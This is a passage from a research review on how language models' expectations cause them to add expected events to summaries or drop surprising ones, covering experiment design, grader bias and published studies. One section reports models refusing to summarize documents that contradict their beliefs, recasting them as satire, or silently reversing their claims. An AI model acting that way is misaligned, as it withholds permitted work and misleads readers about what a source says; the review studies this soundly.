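In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) extended the method to GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. To measure its expectations about lifespan, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the answer and used it as the next man's age. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. The lifespan chains settled after about two steps, and the film earnings chains after 11.

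The most common values in GPT-4's answers about everyday quantities matched people's. For the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate, its answers were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths compared the results with human data by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. They also tested whether the measured priors predicted GPT-4's other judgments, and the support for this was modest. When GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switched on a gene, predictions from the measured prior had a correlation of 0.86 with its answers, compared with 0.85 for predictions from a prior that treated every strength as equally likely.

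Their coin-flip result has another explanation. They told GPT-4 how many of 10 flips had come up heads and asked it to predict 100 more, then used its answer to generate the next 10. The chains ended near all heads or all tails, as if GPT-4 expected coins to be completely biased. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a model with no such expectation could produce the same pattern. If the model repeats the proportion it was shown, so that 7 heads in 10 become 70 in 100, chance will sooner or later produce 10 heads or none, and the chain will stay there.

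Cui and Yu test for a real prior by starting the chains from different numbers of heads. A real prior should produce the same ending each time. They tried six models, all since superseded. GPT-4o mini failed the test, and its endings followed the starting values almost exactly as the copying explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with answers centered on half heads. GPT-4o always ended near all heads, but only because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. All six models passed the test on lifespan.

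A more direct method is to read the probabilities a model gives to "heads" and "tails". *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, even when the prompt said the coin had a different bias. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better but still leaned toward heads. This is closer to a summarizing error than the chain results are, because the correct information was in the input and the model's expectation outweighed it.

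Using chains to measure priors also assumes that models reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that Griffiths and Kalish's result carries over to language models if they learn from a prompt in this way. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a consequence of that condition by having a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. The model's own guesses contain no new evidence, so a Bayesian reasoner's probabilities should stay the same on average. The model's probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, which is necessary for Bayesian consistency but doesn't prove it.

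A model may not have a single prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) runs chains in which a model repeatedly redraws one fact about something, such as a cat's breed, given the others, such as its age and coat. The model's answers about breed given coat need not agree with its answers about coat given breed, and in general no single set of beliefs would produce them all. The chain still settles on a compromise among the answers, but that compromise can depend on the order in which the model redraws the facts.

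## How can a test show that expectation caused an error?

To test whether expectation causes errors, researchers can change the background to make an event more or less likely, while keeping everything the sources say about the event itself the same. If the model adds the unreported event more often when the background makes it likely, and controls rule out other causes, expectation caused the extra errors. The test can't identify which summaries contain those extra errors, just as a drug trial can show that a drug cured more patients without showing which ones.

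### Two versions of a fire

A test could use two versions of a set of ten short news reports about a fire at a factory in an invented town. Six reports describe the fire and its aftermath and are identical in both versions. The other four give background and differ between versions.

| | Busy factory | Closed factory |
|---|---|---|
| Background (four reports) | Ninety people work the night shift. The stairs are narrow. | The owner shut the factory in spring and fenced it off. Nobody has worked there since. |
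| The fire (six reports) | It started at 2 a.m., firefighters put it out by 5, and the roof fell in. | The same |
| Injuries | No report mentions any | The same |

The experiment then has five steps.

1. Write about 200 such stories, each in two versions, and include floods, strikes and court cases as well as fires. Keep the two backgrounds equal in length and in the same place in the bundle.
2. Check that the background works. In a separate session, show the model only the four background reports and ask how likely a fire there at 2 a.m. would be to injure someone. Discard stories for which the two answers barely differ.
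3. Ask for a summary of each bundle in a new session, with the same neutral request, such as "Summarize these reports in 150 words". A request that mentions injuries would create an expectation of its own.
4. Give graders the six shared reports and the summary's sentences about the fire, but not the background, so that they cannot easily tell which version they are grading.
5. Compare the insertion rates. The insertion rate is the share of summaries that assert a given event which no source reports.

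Researchers should also repeat the test with several phrasings of the request. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models psychological tasks in 30 phrasings each. Sometimes a model that outperformed another under one phrasing did clearly worse than it under a different phrasing.

### Ruling out other causes

A model that invents things at random should add injuries about equally often in both versions. But a dramatic background might lead to more invention of every kind. To check for this, the researcher also counts how often the model invents a control event that is about as serious as the injuries but that neither background suggests, such as a traffic accident involving the fire crew. If accidents increase along with injuries in the busy-factory version, expectation is not the best explanation. The control event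 has to be fairly broad, because a very specific one would almost never appear.

The six identical reports partly control for misreading, since an ambiguous phrase in them should mislead the model equally often in both versions. But if the background mentioned that a machine burned two workers in 2019, the model might garble the facts by attaching those burns to the new fire, so neither background should mention any injury.

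Reasonable inference is harder to exclude. With ninety people in the building, a careful reader might well think that somebody got hurt, and researchers disagree about whether a summary may say so. *Factored Verification* (2023) counts any claim that the supplied source does not support as a hallucination. If a summary infers that a public transport policy was meant to promote sustainability, that is a hallucination unless the source states that aim. Maynez and colleagues, however, accepted sound inferences. The test can avoid this dispute by using only events that independent readers judge likely but not established. In a stricter version, the researcher adds a sentence to both bundles saying that the fire injured nobody. No one could then defend an injury in the summary as an inference. But the added sentence would probably also prevent most of the errors, so the researcher would need many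 more bundles.

If a test uses real news, the model may remember the event. For *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) took 683 newswire articles and changed the first names, pronouns and titles of the people in them. The models, all now outdated, sometimes used the original person's name instead of the one in the input. A model might likewise report injuries in a fire because it has read about the real fire.

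The model has no memories of an invented factory, so any difference between the versions must come from the documents in the bundle. It still needs general knowledge from training, such as the fact that fires in crowded buildings hurt people. The researcher can remove the need for that knowledge by inventing the pattern as well. Suppose ten reports describe a storm in ten different towns. Nine say the town's mayor rang a brass bell afterward, and the tenth doesn't mention a bell. Nothing in training makes a bell likely, so if the summary says all ten mayors rang one, the expectation came from the other nine reports. Running the fire stories again with a real company's name would show how much specific memories add.

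Comparing likely and unlikely stories from real newspapers would not show that expectation caused an error, because the stories differ in too many other ways. Steen and Markert found that articles mentioning more men were more often about sport, while those mentioning more women were more often about family. On one common measure of gender bias, a program that picked sentences at random scored as more biased than one they had built to be sexist.

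### "Happened" and "may have happened"

Graders should record insertions, such as "The fire injured several workers," separately from hedged guesses, such as "The fire may have injured workers." That guess is reasonable when ninety people were inside, so a grader who counts both as errors will find more errors in the busy-factory version even if the model's summaries contain no false assertions.

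Unsupported denials of injuries give the researcher a second check from the same summaries. "The reports mention no injuries" is accurate for both versions, but "The fire injured nobody" is as unsupported as a claim of injuries, even though the closed factory makes it likely. If expectation is causing the errors, unsupported denials should be more common in the closed-factory version.

### The mirror test

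Expectation can also remove details from a summary. In the mirror test, one of the shared reports says that the fire crew used no water. This is routine in the version where the factory stores a metal powder that explodes when wet, but surprising in the version where it stores furniture. The researcher compares the suppression rate in each version, which is the share of summaries that drop or normalize the event. If 30 of 200 summaries suppress the event when it is surprising and 14 of 200 when it is routine, the rates are 15% and 7%.

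Normalized events are clearer evidence of expectation than dropped ones. A summary may leave out the lack of water to save space, but saving space does not explain writing "firefighters hosed down the building". Models may also keep surprising facts more often than routine ones because they are newsworthy, so the total error count could hide a bias toward the ordinary.

Checking for omissions by hand is slow. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes an automatic method. It changes one fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds" of schools, and leaves the summary unchanged. If the summary covers that fact, a model should then assign the summary a much lower probability. The replacement has to be plausible in context, which may be a problem for the mirror test, where the ordinary alternative is more plausible than the truth in one version and less plausible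 in the other.

### How many stories are enough?

Suppose the summaries add injuries in 18 of 200 busy-factory bundles and 6 of 200 closed-factory bundles. The insertion rates are 9% and 3%, a difference of 6 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.024

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 10.6 points. Expectation probably has some effect, but it could be small or large.

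The control event makes the estimate less certain. If the summaries add a traffic accident in 5 busy-factory bundles and 4 closed-factory ones, that difference is 0.5 points, and subtracting it leaves an effect of 5.5 points with an interval from almost exactly 0 to 11. With 800 stories and the same rates, the interval would be about 2.8 to 8.2. (These calculations treat all the summaries as independent. An analysis that pairs the two versions of each story would usually be a little more precise.)

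The test needs 200 different stories, not 200 summaries of one story. In Steen and Markert's study, one older model invented mostly male names. The score for this imbalance had an interval of 0.35 to 0.40 when they allowed only for the choice of replacement names, but 0.14 to 0.50 when they allowed for the choice of articles.

### When the grader has expectations too

Researchers often use a language model as the grader, and it may find the same things plausible as the model that wrote the summary, so it may miss more of the likely inventions. Suppose that likely and unlikely inventions each occur in 10% of summaries, and that the grader never raises a false alarm but catches only 80% of the likely inventions and 95% of the unlikely ones. The measured rates would be 8% and 9.5%, which would wrongly suggest that unlikely inventions are more common. If the true rates were 12% and 10%, the measured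 rates would be 9.6% and 9.5%, and the difference would almost disappear.

There is a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true rate = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the rate the grader reports, s is the share of real insertions it catches, and c is the share of clean summaries it passes. In the first example c is 1, so the corrected rates are 0.08 / 0.8 and 0.095 / 0.95, both 10%. False alarms matter most when insertions are rare. Suppose 3% of summaries contain an insertion, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean summaries. It then flags about 7.6% of all summaries, and nearly two thirds of the flagged summaries are clean.

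People have to label a sample of summaries to measure s and c separately for likely and unlikely events. Using the average catch rate of 87.5% for both would turn 8% and 9.5% into 9.1% and 10.9%, which makes the false difference larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case, in which a correction that used the same error rates for two models put the wrong one ahead on biology questions with high confidence.

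Researchers can also measure the catch rate by planting errors. For *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, a model rewrites one sentence of a summary so that, for instance, a character who agreed at once now hesitates first. But the planted errors have to be as plausible as the errors being studied. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates detectors that choose between a true and a false answer, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detectors chose correctly in 88–97% of pairs from a standard benchmark, but in only 69–78% when people had written the false answers.

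When language models grade answers, their own beliefs can override the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models to mark answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Both models are now superseded, but the difference suggests that newer graders may be much less prone to this error.

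### Adding chains and people

To measure the effect of repeated summarizing, the researcher gives each new summary to a new session to summarize again, and counts insertions after one, three and five steps. The researcher also runs a version that includes the ten original reports at every step. Comparing the two shows how much of any increase comes from losing the sources.

People can summarize the same bundles to the same length. They should have the reports in front of them, as the model does, and no access to a chatbot.

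Human writers tend to add what they know. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human-written summaries of research papers for general readers with summaries by five models. The human summaries scored below all five models when graders could check claims only against the paper, but not when they could also use outside evidence, because the human writers had added accurate background. This is less of a problem with an invented story, since nobody knows any facts about the factory beyond what the reports say.

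### Experiments that use part of the design

None of the published experiments below combines all these controls.

Steen and Markert's study includes something close to an insertion test. They gave models articles that were identical apart from the names, pronouns and titles. One version of BART, an early summarizing model, described someone as the "first woman" or "first female" to hold a post 23 times, as the "first man" once, and never as the "first male". These changes must have caused the difference, though the expectation came from training. The other models showed no similar pattern. Another experiment similarly changes the name in a biography to see which nationality models supply.

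Steen and Markert also found almost no gender bias in which people the summaries mentioned. To make sure their measures could detect such a bias, they told one model to focus on women, and the scores rose sharply. A test of expectation needs a similar check, or a null result will be hard to interpret.

The closest recent experiment resembles the mirror test. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on turning short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some were made false by swapping real names or dates, and some contained fictional names or dates. With Kimi K3 as the grader, faithfulness averaged 4.49 out of 5 for the true lists and 4.44 for the false ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader, the gap was 0.18, more than three times as large.

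Even the smaller gap may come from the grader. On 648 outputs that people also scored, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false. The difference between those two errors is about four times the effect Kimi was used to measure.

The models often had no expectation for the lists to contradict. Even the best model correctly classified lists as true, false or fictional only about 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the large models scored almost the same on lists they had classed as false (4.92) and as true (4.94), so ignorance doesn't fully explain the weak effect. There were still clear individual failures. Llama 4 Scout was given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and told to keep every value exactly, but it wrote the real year, 1620. The task was also much easier than summarizing ten reports, because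 the models had at most nine facts to express and didn't need to leave any out.

### Word lists given to language models

Several groups have given models the word lists that make people falsely remember hearing "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "dream". De Langis and colleagues showed six models 12 lists and then asked about one word at a time. In this version of the task, people wrongly accept theme words that were not on the lists about 70% of the time.

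| Model | Missing theme words accepted | Other unseen words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2 7B accepted unrelated control words as often as related words. Without those controls, it would have seemed to have the most false memories of the six models.

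Model size does not explain every result. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the missing theme words and 5.3% of other unseen words, while two much smaller open models rejected every theme word. They used only eight lists, so a few words could account for GPT-4.1's result. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

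The word-list task is easier than summarizing in one respect, because the question "Was this word on the list?" specifies what to check. A model summarizing reports of the factory fire isn't asked whether they mention injuries, so it could still add injuries to its summary even if it passed every word-list test.

Being able to look back at the list seems to protect models. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Meaning* that Qwen2.5 7B rejected every theme word when the list was in its context. A search system that stored the words only as numerical representations of their meaning accepted 58% of the theme words, at a setting that rejected all unrelated words.

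*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests this inside single models. Hybrid models combine attention, which can retrieve the exact earlier words, with a recurrent memory, which keeps a compressed running record. The test used 100 lists paired with a word that fit the theme but was missing from the list, 100 matched lists paired with an unrelated missing word, and 100 lists that contained the word. With only the recurrent memory working, the four models accepted between 45% and 99% of the missing theme words. Three of them accepted no more than 10% of the unrelated words, so for those three, the theme of the list caused most of the errors, rather than a habit of answering yes.

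## Do models add expected events to a summary and drop surprising ones?

Language models both add expected events to summaries and drop surprising ones, but the rates in published experiments range from under 1% of summaries to almost half, depending on the model and the material. Most of the results on added material come from models that newer ones have replaced. The controls also vary widely, and several of the best-known findings are weak evidence that expectation caused the errors.

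### Nationalities guessed from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) came closest to a causal test of insertion in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They changed only the person's name in biographical articles, replacing it with one typical of another country. If the summary then gives the person the nationality that the new name suggests, the name caused the error. Systems that stayed close to the original sentences invented nationalities less often than systems that reworded their sources more freely.

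Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, reran the test on 71,763 altered articles while developing a training method to reduce such errors. In one example, BART's summary of an article about a footballer calls the player Indian when the name is Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it is Minh Nguyen. The table gives the share of articles whose summary stated a different nationality from the one in the article.

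| Names in the article | BART | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.84% | 0.03% |
| African | 0.92% | 0.06% |
| European | 7.55% | 0.57% |
| Asian | 13.41% | 2.39% |
| All | 5.61% | 0.76% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the averages, because a model that made nationality errors at random would be unlikely to make them 16 times as often for Asian names as for American ones. But the measure counts any wrong nationality, including one that doesn't match the name, so it may overstate the effect a little.

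Flan-T5, which its developers had also trained to follow instructions, made far fewer of these errors than BART, though this may be because it mentioned nationality less often. Both models are small and long out of date. They also learned to summarize from one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the same kind of training that encouraged additions in Maynez and colleagues' study. The test demonstrates that expectation can cause an insertion, but its results are a poor estimate of how often current models make one.

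### Stereotypes and who did what

Expectations can also bias a model's mistakes about facts stated in the text. In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote matched versions of short scenes. In one scene, two neighbors receive distressing news, and one has to calm the other, who is close to breaking a coffee table. In the version that fits a stereotype, the neighbor who loses control has post-traumatic stress disorder and the other has wavy hair. A second version swaps these descriptions to contradict the stereotype, and a third gives both neighbors the same kind of description. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about who reacted violently.

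All seven models made the most errors when the scene contradicted the stereotype and the fewest when it fitted. The tests covered five kinds of stereotype: age, disability, religion, gender and social class. In 32 of the 35 combinations of model and kind of stereotype, contradicting scenes produced significantly more errors than fitting ones.

The bystanders serve as a control, much like the traffic accident in the factory-fire test. If scenes that contradict a stereotype were just harder to read, models should also have picked the bystanders more often, but they didn't. The increase in errors came from choosing the wrong one of the two contrasted people. The models also gave these wrong answers almost as much probability as their correct ones, so checking for low-probability answers would not reliably catch the errors.

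The study's main score measures statistical significance, which grows with the number of examples, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. GPT-4o mini's overall error rate stayed below 6% in every version, while that of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B exceeded 20%. All seven models are now outdated, and none of them had to write a summary. Asking about one detail directs the model to it, which probably makes the task easier than summarizing, but the wrong answers in the list may also lead it to make errors. Steen and Markert, who did study summaries, likewise suggested that hallucination was a likely cause of the gender bias they measured.

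### Guesses about people in a conversation

People who know each other leave a lot unsaid, so a model summarizing their conversation has many gaps to fill. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) asked GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca 13B to summarize everyday conversations. Two linguists marked every passage that the conversation did not support. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained such a passage. By contrast, earlier research had found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries.

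One of the three researchers, a linguist, then sorted the errors by type. About 38% of the two models' errors were what the paper calls circumstantial inferences, statements that the conversation makes plausible but gives no direct evidence for. These made up 1% of BART's errors.

In one conversation, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and says he has to work late. They argue about who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though neither of them says he is. In another, Peyton complains that Cameron still hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, though Peyton could easily be Cameron's wife. "Honey" seems to have suggested a couple in the first conversation and a parent and child in the second, presumably because of the kindergarten and the video game.

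The newer models made more circumstantial inferences than BART, and the rise in these errors' share from 1% to 38% can't be explained by a fall in other errors alone. Logical errors fell from over half of the total in the older systems to 17% in the newer models, which would raise the share of every other type, but not by this much. If the newer models had made no more circumstantial inferences than BART, they would have had to make only about one thirty-eighth as many errors in total. Alpaca's summaries actually contained errors more often than BART's.

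Researchers disagree about whether these guesses are errors. Ferracane and colleagues argue that some are reasonable, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Parents don't tell each other that Johnny is their son, so anyone else listening has to infer it. A summary that left this out would be accurate but rather unhelpful, and most human note-takers would probably write "their son" too.

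However, speakers can leave out facts they already know, and the model doesn't have those facts. Johnny, for example, might be a nephew or a foster child. In the researchers' medical example, a model summarizing a doctor and patient's discussion of blood sugar might write that the patient has diabetes. Someone who reads that note later will assume the doctor or patient said so.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels a sentence "fabricated" only if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, and puts sentences that depend on outside knowledge in a separate category. This works well when a speaker mentions "Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden". It helps less with Johnny, because no outside source can confirm whose son he is.

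The stricter view seems right whenever somebody will act on the summary, since the writer can always mark a guess with "apparently". For research on expectation, though, it is more useful to know how often the guesses are wrong, and the study can't fully measure that. Linguists invented the conversations in one of its two collections, so guesses about the family there can't be checked against anything outside the text. The researchers also didn't change the clues to see whether the guesses changed. A version in which Greg calls Betsy "boss" would have tested whether "honey" prompted the guess.

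### Added material in news summaries

News reports leave less unsaid, and models appear to add few unsupported facts when summarizing them. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, had 14 models summarize 1,278 news articles. GPT-3.5 split each summary into separate facts and checked them against the article. It labeled 3% of GPT-4's facts as unsupported, compared with 2% for Llama 3 70B and 9% for a small open model, OLMo 7B. These low rates are uncertain because GPT-3.5 disagreed with human annotators on 9% of the facts the annotators checked.

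The researchers then examined 100 unsupported statements from the better models by hand. In 83 of them, the model got something in the article wrong, such as by naming the wrong person or action. The other 17 included outside material; 11 of these came from OLMo 7B and six from all the other models in the sample combined.

OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could check whether its fabricated details came from there. They examined 50 more of its errors and found that 46% added outside material, often about when something happened. For each added fact that they could trace, they searched ten relevant training documents and found no support for it. OLMo was therefore probably not repeating a false statement it had memorized. It could have added details typical of such articles, or random ones.

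The low count of additions is good evidence that capable models seldom add whole events to a news summary. Expectation could still have contributed to the other 83 errors, since the stereotype experiment found distortions of that kind. Testing this would have required checking whether the wrong names and actions were more predictable than the right ones.

The contrast with the conversations fits the Bayesian account of a single retelling, in which expectation has the most influence where the source gives no information. But the two studies also used different models, annotators and definitions, so the type of text may not explain the whole difference. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in both studies.

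### Conclusions broader than the paper's

A summary of research can go wrong without inventing anything, by turning a finding about certain patients into a claim about patients in general. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes:

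- A claim about a measured group becomes a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes advice, so that "patients benefit from this therapy" turns into "doctors should recommend this therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim of this kind. The table shows how many more of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

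| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet but made the other five models worse, DeepSeek much worse. Asking the models to work step by step reduced LLaMA 3.3's count from 69 to 56 but raised DeepSeek's to 48. Because the effect varies, it is worth testing whether adding "be accurate" to a request helps with the model being used. All six models have been superseded, so the table can't show how current ones would respond.

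Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarize medical articles and compared the results with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Repeated tests gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on a single run.

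The evidence that expectation is the cause is weaker. The researchers did not vary how predictable a conclusion was, and two other explanations are at least as good. Short summaries often use the present tense, so a model may broaden a claim by following that convention. It may also drop qualifying words to save space, as in the "Netanyahu arrested" alert. The odds of a broad claim were also 76% lower when the software always chose the most probable token than at a commonly used level of randomness. If a model strongly expected the broad version, removing the randomness should have made that version more common.

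Summaries can also change a text's tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarize news interviews and product reviews. On average, 21.86% of the summaries differed from the original in overall sentiment, as classified by GPT-4o mini. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. This could reflect a pull toward the ordinary, but if most reviews are positive, random classification errors would also move more of them from positive to neutral than the reverse. In the interviews, changes from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative were both common.

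### The capture of Maduro

In January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the morning the news broke, WIRED asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

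In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus notes that ChatGPT said of a news event, "That didn't happen," and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media could have caused the confusion. Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

Whether a chatbot searched the web first matters a great deal when judging what its summary leaves out. A model that answers from training alone has no report of the capture in its input. It can be overconfident about an event after its training ended, but it isn't leaving out a source's report. ChatGPT's reply reads like such an answer. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) uses the episode to ask why chatbots that can search don't always do so, and points out that their makers may not have optimized them for breaking news.

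Perplexity's mistake is more interesting because search is its main purpose. The search may have missed that morning's reports, which would be a retrieval failure. But if it found them and the output still said the capture hadn't happened, the model followed its expectations over its sources, which is the error that matters for summaries.

The question also presupposed the capture. A model will add false claims if it accepts every presupposition, but it will deny surprising news, as ChatGPT did, if it rejects all those that seem implausible.

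Alessa and colleagues tried to measure this problem on a larger scale. They gave models true news items and negated versions of the same items, without the articles, and counted how often a model judged both correctly. Llama 3 8B did so for 26% of pairs from before its training ended and 21% of pairs from afterward. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so the model did barely better than chance even on the older news, and the small drop is weak evidence of how it treats new events.

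### When the document contradicts the model

A true report of Maduro's capture looks much like a false one to a model trained before January 2026, so experiments that put false claims into documents are also relevant to surprising news.

An early example is *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which gave six models questions along with a text containing a wrong answer. Models that had answered correctly without the text switched to the wrong answer more than 60% of the time. As Bayes' rule predicts, they switched less often when the wrong answer was further from the truth, and more often when their original answer had a lower probability. The models are now obsolete, and the task was question answering, where adopting a false answer is a mistake. But a faithful summary has to report what the document claims, even when the claim is false.

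In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. The claim was the point of the document, so a model could not reasonably omit it to save space.

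They tested 22 versions of models from eight families. When simply asked for a summary, all the models with safety or preference training were more faithful to the claims they accepted than to those they didn't, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The model with the smallest gap was faithful only to the claim it accepted in 70 pairs and only to the other claim in 35. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, had the largest gap and faithfully summarized only 66.7% of the documents that contradicted what it accepted. Size also made a difference, with a gap of 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version.

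These figures combine very different kinds of failure. A response counts as unfaithful if the model refuses the task, calls the claim false, presents the document as satire, or reports the opposite of the document's claim. It also counts as unfaithful if the model changes "confirmed" to "claims", which many editors would consider good practice. A summary that reports the claim and adds a separate disclaimer counts as faithful.

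The type of failure matters more than the total. On documents about health, science and social groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. A refusal is inconvenient, but the reader can see it. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases after training on people's preferences between answers. These reversals are much closer to what happened to the explosives in Allport and Postman's Red Cross truck, since a reader of the summary would believe the opposite of what the source said.

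Asking models to reason before summarizing often made the problem worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first, it was faithful to only 10.3% of the documents that contradicted its beliefs and 42.4% of those it should have agreed with. It often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. The researchers had in fact invented the studies, but a user who asked for a summary of a real and surprising study would not want it presented as fiction.

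The matched documents are a strong control, as are the historical, political and unsettled scientific questions on which models have no firm belief. With a simple request, every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of those documents. But the design cannot fully separate expectation from caution. A false claim about a vaccine is both surprising and harmful to repeat, and developers train models not to spread such claims. A model might therefore identify the claim correctly but not repeat it. Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this kind of training. The dataset also includes false arithmetic and harmless factual errors, and they report that unfaithfulness grew less sharply with model size on that material. This suggests that caution accounts for a good part of the gap in the larger models.

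The grader could also be a source of error, since a single model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged all the summaries. It agreed very closely with the reference labels, scoring 0.952, where 1 is perfect agreement. A grader bias like the one Kochelka and colleagues found could matter for a gap of 3.8 points, but it seems unlikely to produce a gap of 32.

Kochelka and colleagues found far less conflict when models turned short lists of facts into sentences. They tested several models from 2026, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The large models added unsupported information to 0.6–0.7% of their outputs, whether they had classed the facts as true, false or fictional. Medium-sized models did so in 1.3% of outputs for facts they considered true and 2.2% for those they considered false. For small models the figures were 3.6% and 7.2%. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative made almost no difference.

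Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the disagreement. Kochelka and colleagues used obscure facts about Czech and Slovak life, on which the models seldom had strong beliefs, while Zahraei and colleagues chose claims that models firmly reject. The Czech and Slovak facts were also mostly harmless, so a model had little reason to withhold them. A surprising but harmless event, such as a fire crew using no water, falls between these cases because a model may firmly expect otherwise but has no safety reason to change it. The small effects in the larger models suggest that they would usually report such an event correctly if the source stated it plainly.

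## What changes when many documents are condensed into one summary?

Most experiments on expectation and summaries give the model a single document, but an analyst or editor may have dozens to summarize. The input is longer, the documents may contradict or copy each other, and some may be out of date. If they don't all fit into the model's input, software has to summarize them in groups. Each of these differences could leave the model with more to guess, but the evidence that they increase invention is uneven.

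### Bundles of two to ten documents

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, tested five models on bundles of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents. They drew the bundles from two existing collections of 500 documents each, one of news articles and the other of conversations. GPT-4o had written the documents from lists of points to include, so the researchers knew which points each document covered. The points did not contradict each other, and each appeared in at least six documents.

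For each bundle of documents, the researchers picked a subtopic on which at least two documents shared points. The model then had to list every point in the documents about that subtopic, one per bullet. GPT-4o mini compared the bullets with the known points, and a bullet that matched none of them counted as a hallucination.

By this measure, 20% to 45% of the bullets about news and 52% to 75% of those about conversations were hallucinations, depending on the model and the number of documents. Going from two documents to ten changed the rate by about five percentage points or less for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B, but raised it by up to ten points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Omissions increased more clearly, with the models covering a smaller share of the known points as documents were added.

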